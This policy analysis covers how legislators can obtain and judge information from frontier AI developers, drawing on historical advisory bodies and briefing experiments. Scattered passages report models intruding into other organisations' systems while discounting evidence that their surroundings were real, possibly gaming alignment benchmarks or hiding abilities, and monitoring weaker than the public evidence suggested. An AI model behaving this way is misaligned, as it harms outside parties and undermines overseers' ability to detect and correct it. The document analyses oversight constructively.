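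The statute strongly protects information that a company volunteers and the programme accepts. Federal and state public-records laws do not apply to it. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Regulators cannot use it against the company either. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year. The statute does allow disclosure to Congress and its committees.

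Companies were slow to submit information. The programme opened in February 2004 and had received about 260 submissions by January 2006, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The auditors found that the Department of Homeland Security had not made clear what information the government needed, how it would use that information or who would see it. Businesses also did not see what they would gain from taking part.

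The comparison with NASA's system is rough, because NASA takes reports from individuals and the other system takes large files from companies. It still suggests that secrecy alone is a weak incentive. A pilot who reports to NASA may avoid losing a licence, while an electricity company that described its weak points got little beyond a promise that officials would not pass the information on.

The programme's secrecy could also stop officials from acting on what they learned. If a company described a dangerous weakness, a regulator could not base a rule or penalty on that submission and would have to find the same facts elsewhere. The government would not tell people living near the site about the weakness. A frontier developer could use a similar programme to file its most embarrassing test results and then argue that nobody may use them as a basis for regulation.

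A California case shows how to limit that risk. Santa Clara County sold a detailed digital map of its land parcels and did not want to release it under the Public Records Act. It submitted the map to the federal programme and claimed that the map was now protected. In 2009 a state appeals court ruled that the protection applies to governments that receive such information from someone else, not to those that submit it, so the county had to release its own copy.

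### Matching the route to the information

A working group can use different routes for different parts of a request. The table shows one possible way to divide the most useful parts among them.

| Information | Route | What legislators could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated use in hiring, lending, health care and similar fields | Invited written evidence | All of it |
| Training compute for each model, including unreleased ones | Confidential filing with an agency | Which legal threshold each released model exceeds |
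| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Full results to an agency, with a briefing for the group | Which tests took place, under what conditions, and the general result |
| Tests that affected outsiders | Report required by statute | Number of events, number of runs and time to discovery |
| Share of AI research that models carry out | Testimony from an outside evaluator, with the evidence held in confidence | The trend and the evaluator's conclusion |

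Each confidential route needs a clause in the statute that creates the group. The clause should exempt submissions from public-records requests, keep them from officials who could sue the company, and set penalties for leaks. It should protect only what the government receives, not the underlying facts, following the reasoning in the Santa Clara case. The state could then still investigate an event it learned about in another way, and a company could not make its own records secret by filing a copy.

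A group without such a clause could send two or three members to read documents at the developer's office and leave without copies. This would reduce the risk of disclosure but not remove it, because members' notes could be public records, and California's law covers documents that an agency has "used" as well as those it keeps. The rest of the group and the legislature would have to rely on those members' account.

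## How far a developer's information can be trusted

A developer is more likely to answer a question if its secrets are protected, but that protection doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct. The usual argument for asking developers is that they know the most about their own models. That is enough reason to trust their answers only if four things are true.

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
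|---|---|
| The developer knows the answer | Nobody at the company looked, or its monitoring missed the event |
| It will give the answer it believes | It would gain from a different law than the one the public needs |
| The group can recognise a misleading answer | Nobody outside can check it, or knows what else the company has |
| Nobody else could answer as well | Customers or government testers hold better evidence |

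Employers often know more than developers about hiring tools, and physicians often know more about medical AI. But a developer may be the only source of information about its unpublished tests and internal deployment, so the other three conditions matter more in those cases.

### What developers don't know about themselves

A blog post on the security content of Anthropic's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An advisory group that asked about the filters during the gap could have received a sincere but wrong answer.

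A company's figures about its own staff can be unreliable too. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

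Some questions currently have no reliable answer. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges similar limits, including that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. A group can at least ask developers to separate what they measured from what their staff think.

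### Advice from someone with an interest

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of advice from an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a slightly different decision. In their model, the adviser can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true.

Suppose a legislature must decide how strict a safety law should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer knows the right level, while the legislature knows only that every level is equally likely. The developer always wants a law 0.1 less strict than the right level, and the legislature knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the law and the level it wants, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

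The developer can't credibly name the exact level. If the legislature believed whatever number it heard, a developer that knew the right level was 0.6 would say 0.5. The legislature couldn't correct for this by adding 0.1 to every answer, because the developer would expect that and say 0.4.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose "low" means that the right level is below 0.7 and "high" means that it is above 0.7. The legislature responds with the middle of the range, 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high".

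| Right level | What the developer wants | Message it prefers | Resulting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Low | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Low | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | Either, since both laws miss by 0.25 | 0.35 or 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | High | 0.85 |

The developer has no reason to lie about which range it is in, so the legislature can believe it. Three messages would not work, because the developer is indifferent at each boundary only if each range is 0.4 shorter than the one below it. Three such ranges could add up to 1 only if the top one had a negative length.

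Without advice, the legislature would choose 0.5, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. With two messages, the error is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or 0.031, so biased advice removes more than 60 percent of that error. But the benefit depends on the size of the bias. The boundary lies at 0.5 plus twice the bias, so if a developer wanted a law 0.25 too lenient, the boundary would be at 1. The developer would then say "low" whatever it knew, and the legislature would learn nothing.

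"High" is also more informative than "low", because it covers a range of only 0.3. A legislature should therefore pay particular attention when a developer admits that its models are dangerous, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 about biological weapons.

The developer is worse off because it lacks credibility. Its expected loss is 0.041 with two messages, but would be 0.010 if the legislature could see the right level for itself. A company that wants only slightly weaker rules therefore has a selfish reason to accept outside checking.

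The legislature could also let the developer choose the law. The result would always be 0.1 too lenient, a squared error of 0.010, which is smaller than the error from acting on the developer's advice. SB 53 similarly lets companies write their own safety frameworks. But if the developer's bias were above about 0.29, the legislature would do better to ignore the developer and choose 0.5.

Real legislatures do not know a developer's bias. The post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an October 2026 exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic who had asked what the company really stood for. Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. The critic pointed to a draft bill the company had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. A committee could reasonably conclude that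 Anthropic wants stricter rules on some points and weaker ones on others, but it would have to guess by how much.

### Who shaped the EU's Code of Practice

Companies often tell rule-writers that a requirement is not feasible, and outsiders can rarely check this. Such claims mattered in 2024 and 2025, when thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

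In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported that model providers had much better access than other participants. The providers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most others had to rely on written comments and large online meetings where they could vote for questions.

A developer's access is easier to document than its influence. Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, made assessing that risk optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The change suited the companies, but that doesn't prove that their workshops caused it. The companies also lost some arguments. The final Code kept a requirement for outside evaluation, with exceptions,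 and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

The companies have a fair case for helping to draw up the Code. The AI Act allows the AI Office to invite them, they have to carry out the Code's measures, and a voluntary code that no developer signs would achieve little. A company's safety engineer may also know that a proposed test would take months, or that a model could easily cheat on it. But because the workshops were separate, an academic who could have disputed such a claim wasn't there to hear it.

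### When silence is bad news

Developers have different incentives when their information can be checked. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality, and can't fake the proof, will usually reveal that quality.

Suppose five developers have certified figures for how often their agents break rules: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times in every thousand runs. Each can publish its figure or withhold it, but not change it. If a legislature assumes that any developer withholding its figure is average, at 3, the developers with 1 and 2 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 4, so the developer with 3 publishes too. That raises the average of the last two to 4.5, so the developer with 4 publishes. Only the developer with the worst figure still withholds it, and everyone can work out what it is.

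This reasoning fails if the legislature doesn't know whether a company has a test result at all. Suppose a test scores risk from 0, the safest, to 1, with every score equally likely, and there is a one in four chance that a developer never ran it. A developer that scored above two-thirds can stay silent and look like one that has no result. Half of the silent companies are then hiding a bad result, and the other half have none. The average risk among silent companies is two-thirds, so a company with a worse score gains nothing by disclosing it.

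A legislature can easily restore much of the pressure to disclose by requiring each developer to state which tests it ran, even if the results stay confidential. SB 53's duty to disclose whether outsiders evaluated a model works this way, and is more useful than it looks. But a company may avoid running a test if it would have to admit that it has the result. The law should therefore specify which tests developers must run for the most important dangers.

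Candid disclosures are a good sign, but a reader can't tell from them whether the developer left anything out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with alarming disclosures it did not have to make, assuming it has not silently left out the worst. The post discusses, for example, a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

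*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means models acting on aims their developer did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The researchers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

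Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for withholding the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a legislator who read only the public version would have overestimated a safeguard that becomes more important as models improve.

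A low rating that depends on limited capability can also go out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers another part of the same document and draws on extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models that existed on July 15, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

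Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review. In return, METR could disclose whether the company had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Any group that accepts confidential submissions should ask for the same terms, so that legislators know which conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

### Penalties for false statements

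SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected cost of a false statement is at most $100,000, not counting damage to the company's reputation.

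Penalties work best for specific facts, such as a count of incidents, and much less well for interpretations. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have been handled better.

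Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The letter was misleading, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove it false, because the test environment was misconfigured and reckless behaviour is not quite the same as a misaligned goal.

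SB 53 also lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. But vague promises make it legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development.

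Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The standard was demanding because it drew on much older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores also measured what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. But even under a more lenient standard, nobody could enforce a promise to do something "as appropriate."

### Whistleblowers

Outsiders can draw conclusions from a company's silence about a test result or an incident only if they know it exists, and an employee can tell them that. SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

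The protection has two gaps that matter to an advisory group. It covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who comes across a problem may not qualify. It also doesn't cover reports to a working group, only those to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

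California's general whistleblower law fills part of the second gap. It protects employees who give information to a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry, if they reasonably believe the information reveals a violation of the law. But an AI company could do something quite dangerous without breaking any law, and an employee who reported it might not be protected. The statute that creates a working group could solve this by adding the group to SB 53's list of recipients.

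A whistleblower may be mistaken, or may have seen only a small part of the company, so a group should treat the whistleblower's report mainly as a reason to request a particular document. Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining whistleblower protection with safe harbours, which shield third-party evaluators from legal action over their testing. The two work well together because an insider often knows where to look for a problem that outside researchers can then try to reproduce.

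### Asking rivals

SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's law on independent verification, makes some use of competition between developers. The text Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to help identify standards and develop criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the Legislature.

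Competitors are particularly useful for testing claims that something can't be done, because one of them may already be doing it. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Where a company scored badly on an item, a legislator could ask why it hadn't done what a competitor had.

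Rivals are much less useful for checking facts about a single company, since OpenAI cannot read Anthropic's transcripts. Rivals also share some interests. If a rule would cost every developer money, their agreement that it is unworkable is weak evidence that it is. Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

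### Independent verification and who pays for it

In independent verification, a body that the developer does not control checks the developer's claims. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", although the criteria are now due by May 2027. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

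LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of the bill in which certification might have protected developers from liability for harm. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over such harm but does not decide it. The change gives developers less reason to take part, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

As of January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. The commission was still in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) examined in July, but it was later removed, and its work went to the existing agency.

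A verification organization may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The organization must not depend on the company for its operations or management. These rules prevent a company from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but they do not prevent it from hiring a different auditor the next year. An auditor may therefore still favour the company in order to keep it as a client.

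The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other people re-check some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

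SB 813 includes none of these three measures. They might achieve less in AI, because a second auditor can remeasure chimney smoke more easily than they can recheck a judgement about misalignment. But random assignment and a common pool would be fairly simple to add to the law, and a levy on large frontier developers could pay for them.

Non-cash help can also make an investigator dependent on a developer. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run an OpenAI model when it investigated an attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigator may need such a model to work through the evidence, and if it cannot afford one, it depends on the company to provide access free.

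Voluntary arrangements have the same weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, who should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei had compared such embedded teams to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

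Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

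METR's record is better than this criticism suggests, since it has repeatedly published unflattering judgements of Anthropic's evidence. It also accepted the company's overall risk rating in its reviews of May, October and November 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much of that agreement is due to the facts. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement after a bad report, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

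SB 813 does not change that, because it does not require any company to hire a verification organization, and it does not give legislators the results when a company does. Each organization must send the Legislature an annual report on its standards, its methods and any changes in funding that affect its independence, but the report need not include the organization's findings about any developer. If the Legislature makes verification compulsory, as the state's November report proposed, it could also require each organization to send lawmakers its main conclusions and state whether any depend on redacted evidence.

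## How technical advice to legislatures has worked in other fields

Reliable evidence does little good until a legislature or agency acts on it. Uptake is the extent to which advice appears in bills, enacted law or agency decisions. It has four stages, and advice can stop at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Legislators or officials quote the advice | They may be defending something they had already decided |
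| Introduced | A legislator puts the advice into a bill | Most bills fail |
| Enacted | The bill becomes law | Amendments may have removed the part that mattered |
| Applied | Agencies and companies do what the law requires | Nobody may be checking |

Several recommendations from Washington State's AI task force, for example, stalled after legislators had introduced them.

A law that matches the advice is only weak evidence that the advice caused it. Legislators may have planned the law already, as with Washington's bill on health insurers. A scandal may have pushed the advisers and the legislators towards the same idea. Advisers also want to succeed, so they may recommend what they expect to pass.

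A law is stronger evidence that advice had influence when it copies an unusual detail that legislators probably would not have chosen themselves. The best evidence comes from comparing policymakers who received the advice with similar ones who did not, but that usually takes an experiment. Counting the laws that match the advice also misses cases where advice persuaded a legislature to drop a bad bill.

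### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because members were tired of depending on the executive branch for technical facts. One complaint in the 1960s was that committees often took advice from scientists who had designed a programme and would spend its money. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history of the agency, also quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who said in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. A state committee that has to ask frontier developers about their own models is in much the same position.

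A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The director sat on the board but could not vote, and the board's chair alternated between the two houses. A study could begin only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board. A committee's senior minority member could ask for a study, but the request had to go through the committee's chair.

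OTA's staff assembled a panel of experts and interested parties for each major study. According to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, each panel met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts. The staff wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree. They kept responsibility for the content, and their reports set out policy options without recommending one. A company on a panel could therefore argue its case, but it could not block a conclusion the way a member of a negotiating group often can.

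OTA was unusually well equipped to obtain company information. Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and federal agencies had to answer the office's requests. The board could also withhold material from public reports under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions, which include one for trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the board issuing any subpoenas. In practice, the office relied heavily on contractors and outside experts, and companies probably volunteered much of the information it got from them.

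The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. For its last decade, Congress capped its permanent staff at 143.

It is hard to tell how much Congress benefited from the money it spent on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, a 1995 commentary in The Scientist, concluded that a report only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact. But OTA's reports did not endorse a particular option, so there was often no recommendation to look for in later laws. Two legislators could use the same report to argue for opposite bills, and it might improve both arguments.

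The most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that reports could take 18 months or more to publish. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders pointed out that the staff also testified, briefed members and wrote shorter papers while the long studies were under way.

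The most damaging complaint was about bias. In the 1980s OTA studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and doubted that it would work as claimed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the work, and they commended it, but Heritage described them as also unsympathetic to missile defence. In the same paper, Heritage praised OTA's independence and quality control.

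Democrats had controlled the House throughout the existence of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and Republicans suspected that the office served the majority's committee chairs, even though its board was evenly divided between the parties. When Republicans took control of both houses in 1995, they were looking for spending cuts, and Congress ended OTA's funding that year. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort in the House, conceded that OTA had good professionals but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Supporters tried to save most of the jobs by moving them to the Congressional Research Service at about two-thirds of the cost, but the transfer never happened.

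Packard was partly right about duplication, since Congress already had other research agencies. But the Government Accountability Office, which eventually took over technology assessment, did much less of it. It did its first assessment as a pilot in 2002, on using biometrics at the border, and had published only 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it created a larger science team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140.

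Congress never repealed the statute for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget had nothing for OTA. A study that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration came out the same year and did not evaluate a revival. Michael McCord, a member of the study's panel, explained that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to bring OTA back, which raised doubts about whether it would keep supporting a new one.

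The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows that a legislature can eliminate a permanent office in a single budget if one party thinks the office serves the other. It is not evidence that OTA's advice was bad, because Congress cut the office during a broader effort to shrink government.

### California's study of oil-well stimulation

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping water, chemicals and sand into a well at high pressure to crack the rock so that more oil or gas can flow. In 2013 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 4, which set rules for fracking and similar treatments that use acid, and ordered an independent scientific study. The law also required oil companies to report every treatment from January 2014, so the researchers could use those reports.

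The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit set up in 1988 at the state's request, ran the study. Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their subcontractors did most of the analysis. The council chose steering committee members from universities, engineering firms and environmental research groups for their expertise and to balance technical viewpoints. Any member could write a dissent, but none did. Eighteen reviewers sent more than 1,500 anonymous comments. The authors had to give a reason for rejecting a comment, and separate monitors decided whether the responses were good enough.

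*An Independent Scientific Assessment of Well Stimulation in California, Volume I* (Long, Feinstein and colleagues, 2015) had only six months of mandatory data to draw on, because the study began so soon after reporting became compulsory. Those months may not have been typical, since the number of reported treatments fell at first as companies adjusted to the law. For earlier years, the researchers relied on published work and on official and voluntary databases, much of which was incomplete and unverified.

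They dealt with this problem by comparing several independent datasets, which largely agreed. They concluded that the findings were "generally accurate, if not precise". Companies fractured about 125 to 175 of the roughly 300 wells they installed each month, and fractured wells produced about a fifth of the state's oil.

The California data also showed that fracking there differed from fracking in other states, which legislators could easily have missed if they had read only about those states. An average fracking operation in California used about 530 cubic meters of water, compared with roughly 16,000 for a horizontal well in the Eagle Ford region of Texas. But the Californian fluid contained more concentrated chemicals, and the wells were usually shallower. A law copied from Texas might have put too much emphasis on water use and too little on what was in the fluid.

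In July 2015, the final part of *An Independent Scientific Assessment of Well Stimulation in California* (Long, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2015) reported that no one had measured the chemistry of the water that came back out of treated wells. Companies put some of this water in pits where it could seep into the ground. The researchers found no record of fracking contaminating groundwater in California, but they also found few investigations designed to look for it. Nobody had measured the environmental effects of many of the chemicals.

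The researchers recommended that companies identify every chemical by its unique registry number and that the state ban chemicals whose environmental effects were unknown. A company that wanted to use an unstudied chemical would then have a reason to get it tested. Under the existing rules, it could keep using the chemical as long as nobody studied it.

Long and colleagues also told the state that it had asked too narrow a question. Most of the environmental harm associated with fracking, such as air pollution near wells and the loss of wildlife habitat, came from ordinary oil and gas production. Only 20 to 25 percent of the state's production depended on fracking, so rules that applied only to fractured wells would not address most of these problems. A group that had kept strictly to its mandate might not have mentioned this.

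The Legislature had ordered the right study but had not made the rules depend on it, and the state wrote them without waiting for these findings. The California Council on Science and Technology released the first volume in January and a briefing for legislators, *An Independent Assessment of Scientific and Technical Information on Advanced Well Stimulation* (2015), the next month. The volumes on health and the environment came out in July, the month the permanent rules took effect. NRDC, an environmental campaign group, complained in *Independent Scientific Study Released on California Fracking and Oil Well Stimulation* that both the rules and a statewide environmental review were finished before the study.

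Some later policy resembles the advice. The researchers had suggested minimum distances between wells and nearby residents, and seven years later, in 2022, the Legislature passed a law against new wells within 3,200 feet of homes and schools. Other health scientists had advised the state in the meantime, so the study may have helped, but the resemblance alone doesn't show how much.

### The Warnock Committee

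The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. IVF creates embryos outside the body, and no British law governed what scientists could do with them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee formally advised ministers, but Parliament would have to pass any resulting law.

The committee's report, the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, came out in July 1984. According to Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here*, the report made 63 recommendations, including one to create a public body to license fertility treatment and embryo research. The best known was that nobody should keep a human embryo alive for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation.

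In November 1983, the members agreed to base that limit on the appearance of the primitive streak, a faint line that forms at around 14 or 15 days and marks where the body will begin to form. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, could explain what happens at that point, but the members could not use biology to decide whether an embryo deserves more protection afterwards. Three members objected to any research on embryos. The limit was a moral compromise that used a biological fact, and it was practical because anyone could count the days.

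Parliament took up one part of the report quickly and banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985. The law on embryo research took until 1990.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1984 | The committee reports |
| November 1984 | The House of Commons debates the report |
| February 1985 | A private member's bill to ban embryo research wins a Commons vote by 238 to 66, but later runs out of time |
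| 1986 | The government publishes a second consultation |
| 1987 | The government publishes its own proposals |
| April 1990 | The Commons votes by 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days |
| November 1990 | The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act becomes law |
| 1991 | A new authority begins licensing clinics and research |

Ministers were reluctant to make government policy on a matter of conscience, and they found it hard to identify a consensus. The minister who opened the 1984 debate told members that the main purpose that morning was to listen (Hansard, the official record, 1984).

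The delay probably saved the committee's main recommendation. If the government had forced a decision in early 1985, the Commons might well have banned embryo research altogether. Scientists and patients spent the next five years campaigning to change members' minds, so they share the credit for the 1990 vote with the committee. Two medical bodies also set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, which put some of the committee's advice into practice before Parliament enacted it.

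The official notes on the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) say that Parliament passed the earlier Act "after consideration of" the Warnock report. That phrase alone doesn't prove much. But Parliament also adopted the committee's 14-day limit on embryo research when it could have drawn the line at fertilisation, implantation in the womb or the first nerve cells, which is strong evidence that the committee shaped the law.

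Updating the law took as long as passing it. According to the UK Government, a review began in 2004, a new Act passed in 2008 and its last provisions came into force in 2010. The 14-day limit stayed in place, partly because laboratories could not keep embryos alive for close to 14 days until 2016.

### Do briefings change what legislators do?

All three cases leave some doubt about what would have happened without the advice. In experiments, researchers can reduce this kind of doubt by choosing at random who receives information.

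The dissertation *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in the lower house of a US state legislature, which it does not name. Most of the legislature's members were part-time and had little staff. A staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, met individually with 76 of the 99 members. The staffer briefed each of them on four bills, chosen at random from 16 on veterans. The staffer explained the problem each bill addressed, what it would change and what it would cost, and left a short written report.

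The main measure was cosponsorship, which means adding one's name to a colleague's bill to show support. Members cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills they had not been briefed on and 13.5 percent of those they had. After adjusting for differences between members and between bills, Zelizer put the effect at 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. That is an increase of about 60 percent, but only about one briefing in 20 produced an additional cosponsor.

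The briefings could also reduce support for a bill. One bill had a serious drafting error, and members who learned about the error were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The sponsor later corrected the error. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one bill, which Zelizer picked out after seeing what had happened.

The briefings had the largest effect on members who usually supported the sponsor's bills, and close to zero effect on those who rarely did. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018), the published article on the experiment, describes this pattern as polarising.

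Zelizer combined this experiment with a second one and estimated that an unbriefed member was 3.5 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill if an officemate had been briefed. A working group with little time could therefore reach more legislators than it meets. But friends often choose to share offices, so members in general may influence each other less.

The experiment has important limits. It shows little about whether briefings change what becomes law, because only six of the 16 bills reached a floor vote and only one of those received any votes against it. No registered lobbyist in the state represented veterans, and hardly anyone opposes helping them. According to Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer also conducted the meetings personally, and a researcher who has studied every bill may be more persuasive than an ordinary staffer.

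### The same facts from a lobbyist

The source of the information seems to matter. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. In the first, a legislative staffer briefed some members on veterans' bills, and a disabled veteran well known in the legislature gave other members the same kind of briefing. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points, while the veteran's had no detectable effect.

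In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to post their support for education funding on Twitter, and emailed research to some of them. Few legislators posted, whether or not they had received the research. This is weaker evidence, because a legislator might agree with an email and still not post about it.

The first experiment assigned only 24 members to the veteran, so the comparison with the staffer is rough. Camp and colleagues also point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while the bill is being drafted. The results suggest that accurate facts are somewhat less persuasive when the person presenting them has a stake in the outcome, but they don't show that companies lack influence over legislation.

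### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured an outcome closer to the last stage of uptake. From 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a national convention, they randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described several studies in which these letters had led more people to pay. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended.

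Interviewers telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32 percent of the towns whose mayors had not been invited used reminders. Attending the session raised a town's chance of using them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21. Town finance staff gave similar answers to the mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

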